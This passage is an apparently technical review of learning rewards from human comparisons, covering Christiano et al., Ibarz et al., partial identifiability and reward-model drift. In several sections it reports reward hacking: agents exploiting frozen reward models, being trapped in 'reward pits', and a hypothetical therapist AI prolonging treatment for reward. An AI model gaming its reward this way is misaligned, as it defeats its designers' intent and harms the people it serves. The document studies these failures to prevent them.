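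*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that giving a Q-learner the bonuses has the same effect on learning as using the potential as its initial estimate of every action's value. A learner that receives the bonuses and one that starts with these estimates but receives no bonuses make the same updates throughout learning. For a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is also indistinguishable.

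As the agent gathers experience and corrects its initial estimates, the potential influences its behavior less and less. If the world changes a year later, an unchanged potential gives no new help, because the agent is in the same position as one that started with good estimates long ago.

A bad initial guess for the potential does more harm when the agent learns from a single stream of experience. A potential that wrongly rates a dangerous state highly will draw the agent towards that state until experience corrects the estimate. The theorem guarantees that the potential does not change which policy is best, but an agent that has wrecked its machine cannot follow that policy. Even without such accidents, an agent much smaller than its world may never reach the best policy. Two potentials that both satisfy the theorem can then lead it to different approximations of that policy, which earn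 different amounts of true reward.

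## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Shaping starts from a reward that someone has already written, but for many tasks nobody can write one. Most people can recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, but few could write a formula for one in terms of the robot's joint angles. The alternative is to have people judge the agent's behaviour and to train a reward model on their judgements.

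### Ratings from a trainer

The simplest judgement is a number. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people watch an agent play Tetris and respond to its moves with numerical signals. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the move with the highest predicted signal. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a trainer. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue for the approach in areas such as driving and investment, where learning through many trials could cause harm or lose money.

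A TAMER agent treats each rating as the trainer's judgement of how good an action is in the long run, so it does not add up future ratings. This helps it avoid a problem that MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where agents that maximise the total of people's ratings often find loops in which the praise outweighs the criticism. Klassen's cyclist gained by riding back and forth in much the same way.

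TAMER assumes that people rate an action the same way regardless of what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, some saw an "alright" dog that made a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog made the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the dog's first step in that round 9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

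So people seem to rate an action partly by whether it improves on the agent's usual behaviour. The corresponding quantity in reinforcement learning is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which is the return from taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, minus the return from following $\pi$ throughout. As the agent adopts a good action, the advantage of that action shrinks to zero, and trainers do tend to praise less as an agent improves. COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses each rating as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly, with no reward model in between. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each.

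Under TAMER, the same robot sometimes stopped doing what its trainer had just rewarded. The trainer first gave it many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once more for this, and it drove forward, because TAMER treated the single small reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying still.

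If a trainer's standards rise over an agent's long life, the growing record will contain contradictory ratings for the same action, even if nobody's goals have changed. Comparisons should be less affected, since the trainer will probably apply the higher standard to both options. COACH also learns only while somebody is watching, and an Atari agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could supervise.

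### From two clips to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues reduced the human effort by training a reward model that supplies the reward when nobody is watching. Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, a program shows an annotator pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The annotator picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The third process trains the reward model to predict the annotator's choices.

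The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number for each step, but the annotator judges whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip and assume that the probability of choosing clip 1 is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players work in a similar way: the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the probability of choosing the first is

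$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1} = \frac{20.09}{20.09+2.72} \approx 0.88.$$

Only the difference of 2 matters, so sums of 103 and 101 would give the same answer.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

$$-\mu_1 \ln \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu_2 \ln \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1).$$

The labels $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the annotator chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the annotator chose the second, and one half each for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the annotator chose the first clip and 2.13 if the annotator chose the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the sums is about 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a surprising choice changes the reward model roughly seven times as much as an expected one. A tie pushes the two sums together. The labels don't identify which moment made a clip better, so the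 network has to learn this from many pairs, for instance because annotators repeatedly choose clips in which the ball gets past the opponent.

Annotators sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assume that they answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability from $\hat P$ to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, so a prediction of 0.88 becomes 0.84. The loss from one mistaken label is then at most about 3, however far apart the two clips' predicted rewards are.

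They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, then put the predictions on a common scale and averaged them. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the annotator the ones for which the three models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative pairs, and in some tasks picking pairs at random worked better.

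*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* trained the policy with policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in the expectation that they would cope with a reward that keeps changing. It also collected comparisons throughout training, since reward models built only from early clips sometimes led to bizarre behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips far more consistently than they scored them. In the simulated robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better even when a program supplied exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the reward model had trouble predicting them. On Atari, neither form was consistently better. The reward model also learned more per question from clips than from single frames. Annotators needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers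 used the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length.

### How well it worked

The first tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move to the right. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated annotator, a program that always prefers the clip with more true reward, they slightly outperformed those agents. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions for that task told annotators to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it more than the bonus for staying upright in the original reward function.

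Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal in most of them, but in Q*bert they did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons did better than those trained with a simulated annotator or with the standard algorithm on the game's score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and the human annotators gave it credit for getting close.

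With this method, agents also learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. Annotators took three to five seconds per comparison. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, while the computing cost $25.

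Comparisons can only rank behaviour that the agent produces. In games where random exploration almost never reaches anything worthwhile, every clip looks equally poor. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore began with recorded games by an expert player. Their agent first imitated these demonstrations and then trained for 50 million steps on a learned reward. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. Annotators received 500 of these comparisons before training and the rest at a rate that fell to about one eleventh of its starting value. In some runs, a program also generated labels by pairing the agent's early clips with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better.

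Ibarz and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a simulated annotator. The table compares the average game scores from these runs with those of Christiano and colleagues' earlier agent, an agent trained on the game's own score, and the human demonstrator.

| Game | Comparisons only, 2017 | Comparisons only, 2018 | Comparisons and demonstrations, 2018 | Game score and demonstrations | Demonstrator |
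|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
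| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, though elsewhere in the paper they name only Private Eye as an exception. They describe performance in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. The Breakout agent also outscored the demonstrator, but its results varied widely between runs, depending on whether it learned to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress.

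The agent trained on the game's score had a large advantage because it received the true reward at every step. The 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, less than 1%. This small fraction is the best argument for using the method in a continually learning agent, which will always have far more experience than anyone can watch.

### Games without endings

Both teams hid the end of each game from the agent, so the learning algorithm treated play as one continuous task. Christiano and colleagues did this because they wanted human feedback to be the only guidance, and endings can reveal information about the task. If a robot's episode stops when it falls over, for example, the agent can learn that falling matters. In most Atari games, the simulated annotator counted the end of a game as a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like any other reward.

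The simulator still restarted the game after every loss, which would not happen on a real production line, so these experiments only partly test continuing tasks. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, Ibarz and colleagues' agent never learned to surface, because the penalty for running out of air was small compared with the reward for the extra shooting it could do by staying down. In Pong and Breakout, human annotators favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so missing the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the agent got an easy hit after the restart.

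### What comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model can predict every comparison correctly and still differ from the true reward, for example in scale, which comparisons hardly determine. Doubling every reward in the earlier example turns the sums of 3 and 1 into 6 and 2, and the predicted probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The scale therefore reflects how consistent the annotator is, not how much anything is worth. If the annotator never errs, a larger scale always fits better, so there is no best value.

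Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in both episodic and continuing tasks. Scale matters once a designer adds a term of fixed size, such as a hand-written penalty for damage. It also affects learning, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned reward every 100,000 steps so that it had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the stored clips. On a long stream, if the stored clips grow more alike as the agent improves, rescaling magnifies the remaining differences between them, and a fixed penalty for damage has less and less influence. Each adjustment also makes the agent's old value estimates wrong. At a discount factor of 0.99, moving the zero point by one standard deviation changes the value of every state by $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$.

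Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward on every step adds 25 to the total for each 25-step clip, so the difference between two clips stays the same. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) note that this unknown constant is harmless in continuing tasks but can change the best policy in tasks where the agent can affect when the episode ends. In their episodic grid worlds, the standard method performed extremely badly until they added a fix for the missing constant. They suggest that this problem may be part of the reason tasks are commonly given a fixed length.

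Rescaling the reward to a mean of zero makes it negative for behaviour worse than the average stored clip. An agent that expects to stay below that average therefore has a reason to break its machine, because it would earn zero from then on.

Comparisons can also fail to reveal the sizes of rewards. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns −10 half the time and 11 the other half. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win is 9 instead of 11, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. An annotator who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. Knox and colleagues use this example to prove that error-free comparisons may not determine the best policy. Errors help if they are more frequent when two clips are close in value. If the rewards are divided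 by ten, so that the wins are 1.1 and 0.9, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators prefer the win to safety 75% and 71% of the time, and enough comparisons would reveal the difference.

If annotators always prefer the clip without a crash, the designer learns that crashes are bad but not how much delay is worth accepting to avoid one. This limitation affects episodic and continuing tasks equally but is likely to matter most for rare disasters.

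The general problem is partial identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit even infinitely many demonstrations or comparisons equally well. The paper characterises each data source by the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same, and each use of the reward by the changes that would leave its result the same. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. An unknown constant added to the reward at every step is therefore harmless when choosing a policy for an endless task, but in an episodic task it can change which policy is best.

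### What annotators actually compare

All of this assumes that annotators choose between clips by adding up the rewards in each, which Knox and colleagues doubt. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the standard model predicts that annotators will choose each equally often, but most people would surely prefer the first.

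They propose that people judge a clip by its regret relative to the best policy. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big],$$

where $V^*$ is the return of the best policy from a given state. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. The other wastes two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4. Putting these numbers into the same logistic formula gives a 98% chance that an annotator prefers the first clip.

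To test this, Knox and colleagues taught online participants the rules of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They measured how well each model predicted the choices using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few comparisons, though both models succeeded with enough data. The evidence comes from one small game whose rules the participants had just learned, and neither model predicted their choices very well.

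The regret model, however, requires computing the best policy for every candidate reward function, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate even on a grid. It also assumes that annotators recognise the best behaviour when they see it. When an agent is much smaller than its world and keeps meeting situations that nobody has seen before, neither the agent nor its annotators can be expected to know the best behaviour.

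*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge behavior by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged it by summed reward.

 In that case, the reward learned for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\hat r = r + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

This is the original reward plus a potential-based bonus, so the best policy stays the same. The best action in each state earns exactly zero, but the learned reward is only approximate, so a small positive error anywhere can let an agent accumulate reward by going round in circles. In their discussion of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2026) report that agents trained on such approximations did poorly in several episodic environments.

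A reward model that scores a state and an action can also become wrong when the world changes, because the score includes the value of where that action used to lead. Suppose annotators preferred clips in which a delivery van turned left at a junction, because that was the quickest way to the customer. If that road closes, the goal is still to deliver quickly, but the learned reward continues to favour turning left.

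### Means that become ends

The bonus in the last formula is harmless because it subtracts $V^*(s)$ when the agent leaves a state. A reward model that scores only the current state cannot represent this subtraction. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single moves from the same starting state, the learned reward equals $V^*$ plus a constant, provided the comparisons connect all the states. The agent then gets reward on every step for being in a promising position, even if it never makes use of it. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

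Their main example is a continuing task with three states. The agent waits in a common state that earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. After leaving, it passes through an intermediate state that earns −1, reaches a goal that earns a large reward, and returns to the common state. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and the goal earns 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward model gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because annotators like to see the agent there. A round trip then earns about 1.03 per step in predicted reward, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. This happens whenever the predicted reward for the intermediate state is above 0.99, about 1% of the reward for the goal.

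According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is vulnerable when the agent cannot return to the real goal often but can stay in or revisit a promising state without limit. Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and in one of Ibarz and colleagues' runs with a frozen reward model, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward model assigns reward to short periods in which a patient resists a compulsion, a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist can earn more reward by repeating the early step than by finishing the treatment.

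Annotators can create the same problem by deliberately trying to help the agent. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only what happened in the clip, but the annotators still tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a useful direction. These hints created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent became trapped in repetitive behaviour, although they had expected the hints to help in games that need a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Random labelling errors, at a rate of 5 to 10%, worsened performance in this game but had little effect in most others. Human labels gave better results than simulated ones only in Beamrider, and gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and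 Pong.

It is hard to predict which hints will help. Rewarding Ant for standing upright worked well, presumably because a robot can stand upright and walk at the same time, whereas an agent that stays on a ladder cannot also fetch the key. In an episodic game, a time limit at least bounds the reward an agent can collect by staying somewhere like the ladder. An agent whose experience isn't divided into episodes can stay there indefinitely unless somebody notices and adds comparisons that lower the reward for doing so.

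Marklund and colleagues still treat the 2017 procedure as the common approach to reward learning, and they prove severe failure only in the three-state example. They leave for future work how often the problem arises in real environments and how to prevent it. One possible remedy is to train the reward model with a more realistic account of how people choose, so that it attributes some of their preference for a promising position to what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example even slight confusion makes the agent stop short of the goal.

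## Keeping the reward model accurate as the agent and its goals change

Annotators judge the agent's current behaviour by their current goal. A continually learning agent will later behave differently, and its owners may want something else. A reward model trained on the earlier judgements can therefore be accurate in the first month and badly wrong by the twelfth.

### Three causes of drift

Reward drift has three causes: the agent reaches states for which the reward model has no labels, the goal changes, or the reward model forgets what it learned or loses its ability to learn.

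*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change in a data stream. Virtual drift means that a classifier's inputs move into a new region while the right answers for old inputs stay the same, and real drift means that the right answer for an old input changes. The distinction also applies to reward models. One easily overlooked form of virtual drift is zoom-in drift, in which the inputs concentrate in a region where the model had only a few examples. An improving agent constantly causes this kind of drift. If it now spends most of its time in situations that made up 1% of the early clips, errors that hardly mattered before affect most of its reward.

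A designer can watch for drift by having the reward model predict the label of each new comparison before training on it, which Cossu and colleagues call prequential evaluation. A fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause of the problem. To find it, the designer can check the model against its old labels and ask annotators to judge some of the old pairs again.

| Cause | Model's accuracy on new clips | Model's accuracy on old labels | Annotators' answers on old pairs | Remedy |
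|---|---|---|---|---|
| New states | Falls | Stays the same | Stay the same | Label clips of current behaviour |
| Changed goal | Falls | Stays the same at first | Change | Collect new labels and reduce the weight of the old ones |
| Forgetting | May stay the same | Falls | Stay the same | Train on the old labels again |
| Lost ability to learn | Stays low despite training | May stay the same | Stay the same | Train a new network on the same labels |

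Some answers will change only because annotators are inconsistent. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators had error rates of 5 to 10%. If errors are independent, those rates would change the answers to between 9.5% and 18% of repeated comparisons even if the goal stayed the same. Answers can also change because the world did, as when a road closes on a delivery van's route. Still, repeating the comparisons for 200 old pairs takes only 16 minutes at 750 comparisons an hour, the rate that Ibarz and colleagues assume.

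### Labels from the start of training only

The Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues provide early evidence about how well a reward model handles new states. In one variation, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, when the agent was still untrained. The resulting agents did poorly, although they had nearly as much feedback as usual (5,000 simulated comparisons instead of 5,500), all of it about early behaviour.

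In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that the distribution of states the agent visits changes during training, so a reward model built on early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so clips of its play presumably contain plenty of information about missing and almost none about winning a point.

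This failure is mild in terms of score, because an endless rally earns zero and an untrained player loses heavily. It is also stable, because in a continuing task nothing would interrupt the rally and the agent would have little reason to try anything else.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on a full set of labels is good enough to reuse. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the best run with 6,800 labels, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that trained alongside a changing reward model, even though having a finished reward from the first step should have made its task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score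 collapsed.

Human error is an unlikely explanation, because a program generated the labels from the game's score in most of these experiments. The reward models had not obviously failed to learn from their labels either. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the games where the new agents exploited the reward, the reward model's loss stayed fairly close to the lowest value the labels allowed.

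Ibarz and colleagues suggest that the problem is timing. A comparison gives the reward model information about the total reward over 25 steps, but very little about when within those steps the reward is due. If the model gives the reward when a character reaches for a key, a moment before the game awards the points, the total over the clip is still right in ordinary play, because the character nearly always goes on to take the key. But an agent can collect this reward repeatedly by reaching for the key and drawing back without taking it. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true rewards agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, but they measured this on an agent that had already trained successfully. A new agent can visit different states, where the agreement may not hold.

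If labelling continues, annotators can mark down an exploit once it makes up a significant part of the agent's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. During normal training, they saw temporary episodes in which the score fell while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

This is good evidence that fresh labels can repair a reward model that lacks coverage, at least while the goal stays the same. It also suggests that designers should be wary of giving one agent's finished reward model to another. The evidence comes from nine games, though, and the published curves for the three failures show one run each.

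The Atari experiments ran for fifty million steps and did not test changing goals, because the score always meant the same thing. The game restarted after every loss, so a temporary episode of reward hacking did no lasting damage, whereas a factory robot could wreck its machine during one. The experiments were also too short to reveal an exploit that takes a year to find. Fresh labels only bring the reward model closer to what annotators choose, which did not help the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

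### The label budget

The full schedule of 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps averages one per 7,350 steps. At the game's normal speed of 15 steps a second, that is one comparison about every eight minutes for 39 days. An agent that played for a year at the same average rate would need about 64,000 comparisons. At 750 an hour, judging them would take 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. It would take much longer for tasks that are slower to judge than a pair of 1.7-second clips, such as checking whether a program works.

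The average hides how much of the feedback came early. After collecting 500 labels before training, Ibarz and colleagues reduced the rate roughly in proportion to $5{,}000{,}000/(T+5{,}000{,}000)$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far. The rate that yields 6,800 labels in total gives a running count of about

$$N(T) \approx 500 + 2{,}627\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{5{,}000{,}000}\right).$$

Under this formula, 34% of the labels arrived before or during the first tenth of training and only 23% during the second half. The interval between labels grew from about two minutes of play to 23 minutes.

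A logarithm grows very slowly, so this schedule would leave a long-lived agent with almost no feedback. If the same agent played for another year, it would receive only about 5,900 more labels, and by the end they would arrive 3.7 hours apart. If the goal changed then, the agent would need about eleven weeks to collect as many labels as it had before training began.

Delays in labeling can matter as much as the number of labels. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, they collected labels about every six hours. Because the agent trained faster than real time, an exploit could continue for about 1.2 million steps, equivalent to 22 hours of play, before anyone judged it.

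### When to ask and which clips to ask about

Christiano and colleagues slowed their labelling as training progressed because they wanted an accurate reward model from the start but also needed to adapt it as the agent reached new states. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. On Atari, they trained the reward model before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that it would irreversibly learn a bad policy from a meaningless reward. This precaution is even more important for an agent that cannot start again.

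Requesting labels less often over time suits an agent whose behaviour settles down. If the behaviour never settles, it seems better to keep a minimum rate indefinitely and request labels more often when prequential accuracy falls. Detecting a fall also takes time. If accuracy is normally 90%, an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop to 80%. At one label every eight minutes, collecting 100 labels takes more than 13 hours.

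Methods that compare new observations with old ones can detect changes sooner than methods that track errors, because they need no labels and can run at every step. Cossu and colleagues recommend comparing observations for virtual drift and tracking errors for real drift. A goal can change without changing the observations, so only new judgements can reveal the change.

The timing of human labelling also affects which states the labels cover. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human feedback sometimes did worse than simulated feedback partly because contractors labelled at uneven rates, which concentrated their labels in narrow parts of the state space. When an agent learns from a continuous stream of experience, an annotator who works only on weekday mornings would create a similar gap.

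The designer must also choose which clips to show. Ibarz and colleagues tried the earlier method of showing pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but went back to picking clips at random because disagreement gave no better results and slowed reward model training. Disagreement can reveal states that lack labels, but it is poor at detecting a changed goal, because reward models trained on the same outdated labels will probably agree on the outdated answer. Pairs chosen by disagreement also tend to be difficult, which makes prequential accuracy look worse than it is, so a designer who uses this method needs some random pairs to measure accuracy.

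Choosing clips at random is a slow way to find rare behaviour. If an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's time, about 2% of random pairs of clips will include it. At the final labelling rate in the Atari schedule, the first such pair would come up after about a million steps on average, or 19 hours of play. Since an exploit raises predicted reward, the designer could find it sooner by also asking about clips with unusually high predictions.

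### How much old labels should count

After a change of goal, old labels actively mislead. Suppose a building's owners used to prefer warm rooms to low bills and now prefer the reverse. If $n_{\text{old}}$ stored comparisons favour warmth and $n_{\text{new}}$ favour low bills, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when it predicts a preference for warmth with probability $n_{\text{old}}/(n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}})$. The corresponding difference in reward is

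$$\hat r_{\text{warm}} - \hat r_{\text{cheap}} = \ln\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

With 1,000 old labels and 500 new ones, the difference is 0.69 in favour of warmth, and the agent keeps pursuing the old goal. The difference changes sign only once the new labels outnumber the old.

Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and sampled them uniformly, which is reasonable for a game whose score never changes. Under the same rule, an agent with a year of labels would need roughly another year of them to reverse a preference. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have enough weight. If all the labels concern the preference in question, 1,500 new ones would reverse it, which would take just over eight days at one label every eight minutes.

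But a buffer of 3,000 labels covers only 17 days at that rate. A heating system would lose all its winter labels by summer, even though people's preferences for winter had not changed. Cossu and colleagues describe the same conflict between two research traditions. Streaming methods adapt quickly but relearn an old pattern from scratch if it returns. Continual learning methods preserve old knowledge, but they mostly assume that new information does not contradict it.

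A year of Atari clips at the average rate would take up less than 100 gigabytes, so a designer could keep all the labels, record when and under what instructions annotators gave them, and decide later which to use. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through their recorded history while their weights stay fixed. It notes that old feedback can become useless or misleading after a change, and useful again if an earlier goal returns. It argues that average return alone is a poor measure of such agents and recommends measuring how they recover after a shift and how much outdated evidence harms them. A designer could measure a reward model's recovery by counting the new labels it needs before it predicts the new preference.

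*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model to predict that annotators will choose the preferred clip with probability $1-\lambda$ instead of 1, to reduce overfitting. If annotators always gave the same answer when comparing two clips, the best-fitting difference in total reward would normally grow without limit, but with $\lambda = 0.05$ it is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. A limited difference should also take less training to reverse if preferences change.

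### Relabelling stored experience

Correcting the reward model doesn't immediately correct the agent. Many algorithms store experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues used a buffer that held a million steps of the agent's play, and updated the reward model every 100,000 steps. If each step had kept its original reward, the buffer would have held rewards from about ten versions of the reward model. An exploit that annotators had already marked down would have kept its old, high reward until it left the buffer, up to 18.5 hours of play later.

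PEBBLE, a 2021 method for learning from comparisons, relabels stored experience with the current reward model. Bai and colleagues do the same in their algorithm, SEER, recomputing the reward for all past experience in the buffer after every update of the reward model. This lets the agent keep using old experience and reduces the disturbance from a changing reward.

Ibarz and colleagues had reached the same result in 2018 by storing no rewards and computing them with the current reward model each time the agent sampled a batch of experience. The agent learned from 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so it needed about 800,000 reward computations per update of the reward model, compared with a million for relabelling the whole buffer. Christiano and colleagues had less need for either approach, because their policy-gradient algorithms learned from recent experience and then discarded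 it.

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but not the agent's value estimates, which reflect the old rewards until further training changes them. It also depends on the stored experience still matching the world. If a road has closed, relabelling a past journey along it doesn't help, because the van can no longer make that journey. An agent with too little memory for a replay buffer has nothing to relabel, so it can learn the corrected reward only from new experience.

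SURF, a related method that Bai and colleagues use for comparison, supplements a small set of labels with pseudo-labels, which are the reward model's own predictions about pairs that nobody has judged. This could backfire after the goal changes, because the pseudo-labels would reinforce the old preference until enough real labels contradicted it.

### When users' preferences reverse

The Atari experiments had a fixed goal. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tested changing preferences in a system that chooses one of four chatbot responses for a user and sees only the user's rating of that response. The data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. A small reward model learned each user's tastes from comparisons. The researchers then reversed some users' ratings, so that each person's favourite response became their least favourite, and let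 the system continue learning over ten passes through the data.

The table gives average reward after ten passes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The frozen system stopped updating its reward model before the reversal. The "greedy" system updated its model and always selected the response with the highest predicted reward. The other two systems also tried responses they were uncertain about, and only PEARL could become less certain after an error.

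| Users with reversed ratings | Frozen | Greedy | Exploring, no forgetting | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.664 | 0.684 | – | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of the users had reversed, the frozen model did worse than choosing at random. Updating the model gave the largest single improvement, 0.060 when half the users had reversed. Exploration added another 0.015, and PEARL's form of forgetting added a further 0.025.

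PEARL keeps a running average $\varepsilon_u$ of its recent prediction errors for each user $u$. It selects the response $k$ with the highest value of

$$\mu_k + \gamma\,\varepsilon_u\,\sigma_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating and $\sigma_k$ measures how little evidence the system has about responses of that kind. Here $\gamma$ is a fixed weight on exploration, not a discount factor. When predictions are good, $\varepsilon_u$ is small and the system mostly selects the response with the best prediction. When a user's tastes change, the errors grow and the system tries other responses.

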